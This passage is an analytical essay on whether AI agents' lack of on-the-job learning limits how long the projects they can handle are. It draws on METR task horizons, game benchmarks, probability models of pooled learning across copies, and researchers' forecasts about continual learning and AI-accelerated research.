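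Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the jobs Patel described, and that companies just hadn't made it easy to use. Patel had considered having a model build its own practice problems from high-level feedback, but thought this would be very hard and might not work for every kind of task. Self-distillation makes Greenblatt's view more plausible, at least for facts and well-defined skills.

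### Broad training instead of experience

A model that already knows a trade has less to learn at each workplace, which is part of Amodei's case against Patel. The contractors in METR's maintainer comparison, for example, spent time learning tools that the models already knew. Such a model may skip much of what a newcomer spends the first month learning.

Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. To see whether that explained their success, Epoch also ran tests with the sequel, which came out in 2026.

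| Game, at its hardest setting | GPT-6 Astra's wins | Top human players' estimated wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher score doesn't mean that Astra played the sequel better. But Astra won a third of its games, which shows that a model can be competent at something it has less knowledge of. Top players have practised far more than a person could in a four-week project, so the gap between them and Astra overstates what an agent loses by not learning on the job. It would be fairer to compare Astra with someone in their fourth week of playing.

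Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, disagrees with Patel and has argued that AI systems don't need to learn as people do. An agent that rereads a codebase every morning hasn't learned it as an employee would, but its employer has little reason to care if the agent then makes the right change. Models mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 through context and notes alone, which supports this view.

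Lambert's reply depends on the substitute producing comparable work, which is less likely when the agent has to learn one person's taste. For example, an editor could give an agent every past draft and still have to reject the next draft it writes.

### Lessons from many copies

Patel expects copies of a model to combine what they learn in different jobs, which no employee can do, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thinks such a model could become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further improvements to its algorithms.

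Suppose a certain payment fault appears in a fraction f of projects. The chance that at least one of n copies meets it, with one project each, is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one project in 1,000, a programmer who does ten projects has a 1% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 copies of a model do one project each, the chance that at least one sees it is 63%, and with 5,000 copies it is 99%. Pooling what the copies learn can therefore teach the model about rare problems that most people would never encounter.

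The same formula shows why the benefit of more copies declines. The first few copies find the common problems, and later ones mostly meet them again. Patel argued in his December 2025 essay that the first 1,000 agents deployed as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see little that the others had missed.

Pooling doesn't help with facts that exist in only one place, such as the reason for the shop's second refund run. Lessons that a company pools in its next model release may also arrive after a four-week project has finished. The agent would then start its next project with better general skills but no more knowledge of the new client.

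### Projects sorted by what they require

The absence of on-the-job learning should slow the growth of time horizons only on projects where agents must learn a lot as they work and can't easily store what they learn. The table applies this to projects of several weeks, except in the last row.

| Type of work | Example | What an agent must learn on site | Should horizon growth slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
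| Clear goal with automatic checks | A compiler or the genomics model | Mostly things that tests reveal | Not for this reason |
| Faults in a complex system | Tracing lost payments | Facts that fit in notes | Slightly, if the agent misuses its notes |
| Linked work in one organisation | The chip team's patch | Many facts, some known only to colleagues | Yes, until agents can get those facts and use notes reliably |
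| Work to one person's taste | Editing Patel's podcast | Preferences, from a few reactions | Yes, probably for longer |
| Open-ended research | Designing a new AI evaluation | Some facts, but mainly judgement that takes years to develop | Yes, but mainly because judgement is weak |
| A permanent job | Six months or more on one team | Context, preferences and some skill | Yes, increasingly with time |

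For linked work, the slowdown depends on how often the agent loses or ignores something important. Suppose a project produces ten facts a week that matter later, and failing to use any one ruins the result. The formula for error-free runs then gives the project length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Chance of using each fact correctly | Facts before success falls to 50% | Project length |
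|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 14 | 1.4 weeks |
| 99% | 69 | 7 weeks |
| 99.9% | 693 | 69 weeks |

Losing a fact does less harm in real projects than in this calculation, since an agent can often rediscover the fact or repair the damage. But in the calculation, halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of project an agent can handle, so frozen weights needn't impose a fixed limit. Agents could keep taking on longer projects of linked tasks as long as they get better at keeping and using notes.

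Preferences are harder because better storage doesn't get the agent more reactions from the client. The agent can ask questions or show several versions of a draft, and a model with better training may need fewer reactions. If neither works, the agent will keep producing competent work that the client wants to change. On a four-week project, that may mean extra rounds of revision rather than failure. In a permanent job, the reviewer might have to keep correcting the same things indefinitely.

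METR's tasks wouldn't reveal a slowdown of this kind because they are self-contained. The slowdown would appear as a widening gap between agents' results on those tasks and their results on equally long projects inside companies. Today's gap isn't enough to establish a slowdown, because poor judgement also produces a gap.

### Research as the deciding case

Open-ended research affects how long the limit lasts more than the other categories do, because AI research could produce better learning methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. At best, the agents achieved 15% of the technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

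This early test covered only one technique, and it required matching a published breakthrough, which most human research projects wouldn't do either. But the technique was the kind that agents would have to invent to overcome their own lack of learning.

In June, METR also thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain, but still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely.

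Agents can speed up research without automating all of it. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People there still choose many of the research directions, so agents' weak judgement does less harm than it would if they worked alone.

### Forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel in 2025 with a much earlier date for human-like learning. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and then speed up research enough that advances otherwise due in 2032 would arrive in 2028. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job with AI in February 2026. The AI failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

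| Forecaster | Made | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for invoices | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | AI learns on the job in the way Patel describes | 50% by the end of 2028 |
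| Patel | December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Anthropic has models that learn continually | A good chance within one or two years |
| Ho | February 2026 | AI no longer fails all the tasks from his job | By the end of the decade |

For Patel's second forecast to come true, an AI video editor would have to understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would, and AI would have to match people in the same way in every other white-collar job. Amodei's forecast could come true much sooner, with a model that learns continually but less well than a person.

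Patel's position had changed little by December. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, followed by years of gradual improvement. He also doesn't think agents need human-like learning for every week-long project, since he expects them to manage the tax project four years before they can learn that way.

*AI 2027* also describes a scenario of gradual change, in which companies add a round of training every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work. Cursor can already update Composer several times a day, but frequent updates alone haven't produced the learning that Patel and Kokotajlo discussed.

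The first part of Kokotajlo's argument looks stronger than it did in 2025. If METR's recent trend continued, horizons would reach a working month around July 2027, before his date for a superhuman programmer, although succeeding at half of such tasks is a much lower standard than being a superhuman programmer. The second part depends on how much AI speeds up research. Work that would otherwise last from December 2026 to the middle of 2032, about five and a half years, would finish around September 2029 if AI doubled the pace of research throughout. Finishing it by the end of 2028 would require an average speed-up of about 2.7 times.

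That calculation assumes that Patel's date was right for research at the old pace and that progress on learning speeds up as much as the company does. Some of the work may require waiting for real clients to react, and faster research can't shorten that wait much. A four-week project also doesn't require the learning ability Patel set as his standard for 2032. On linked projects with good records, missing learning could stop limiting agents well before they can learn an editor's taste over six months.
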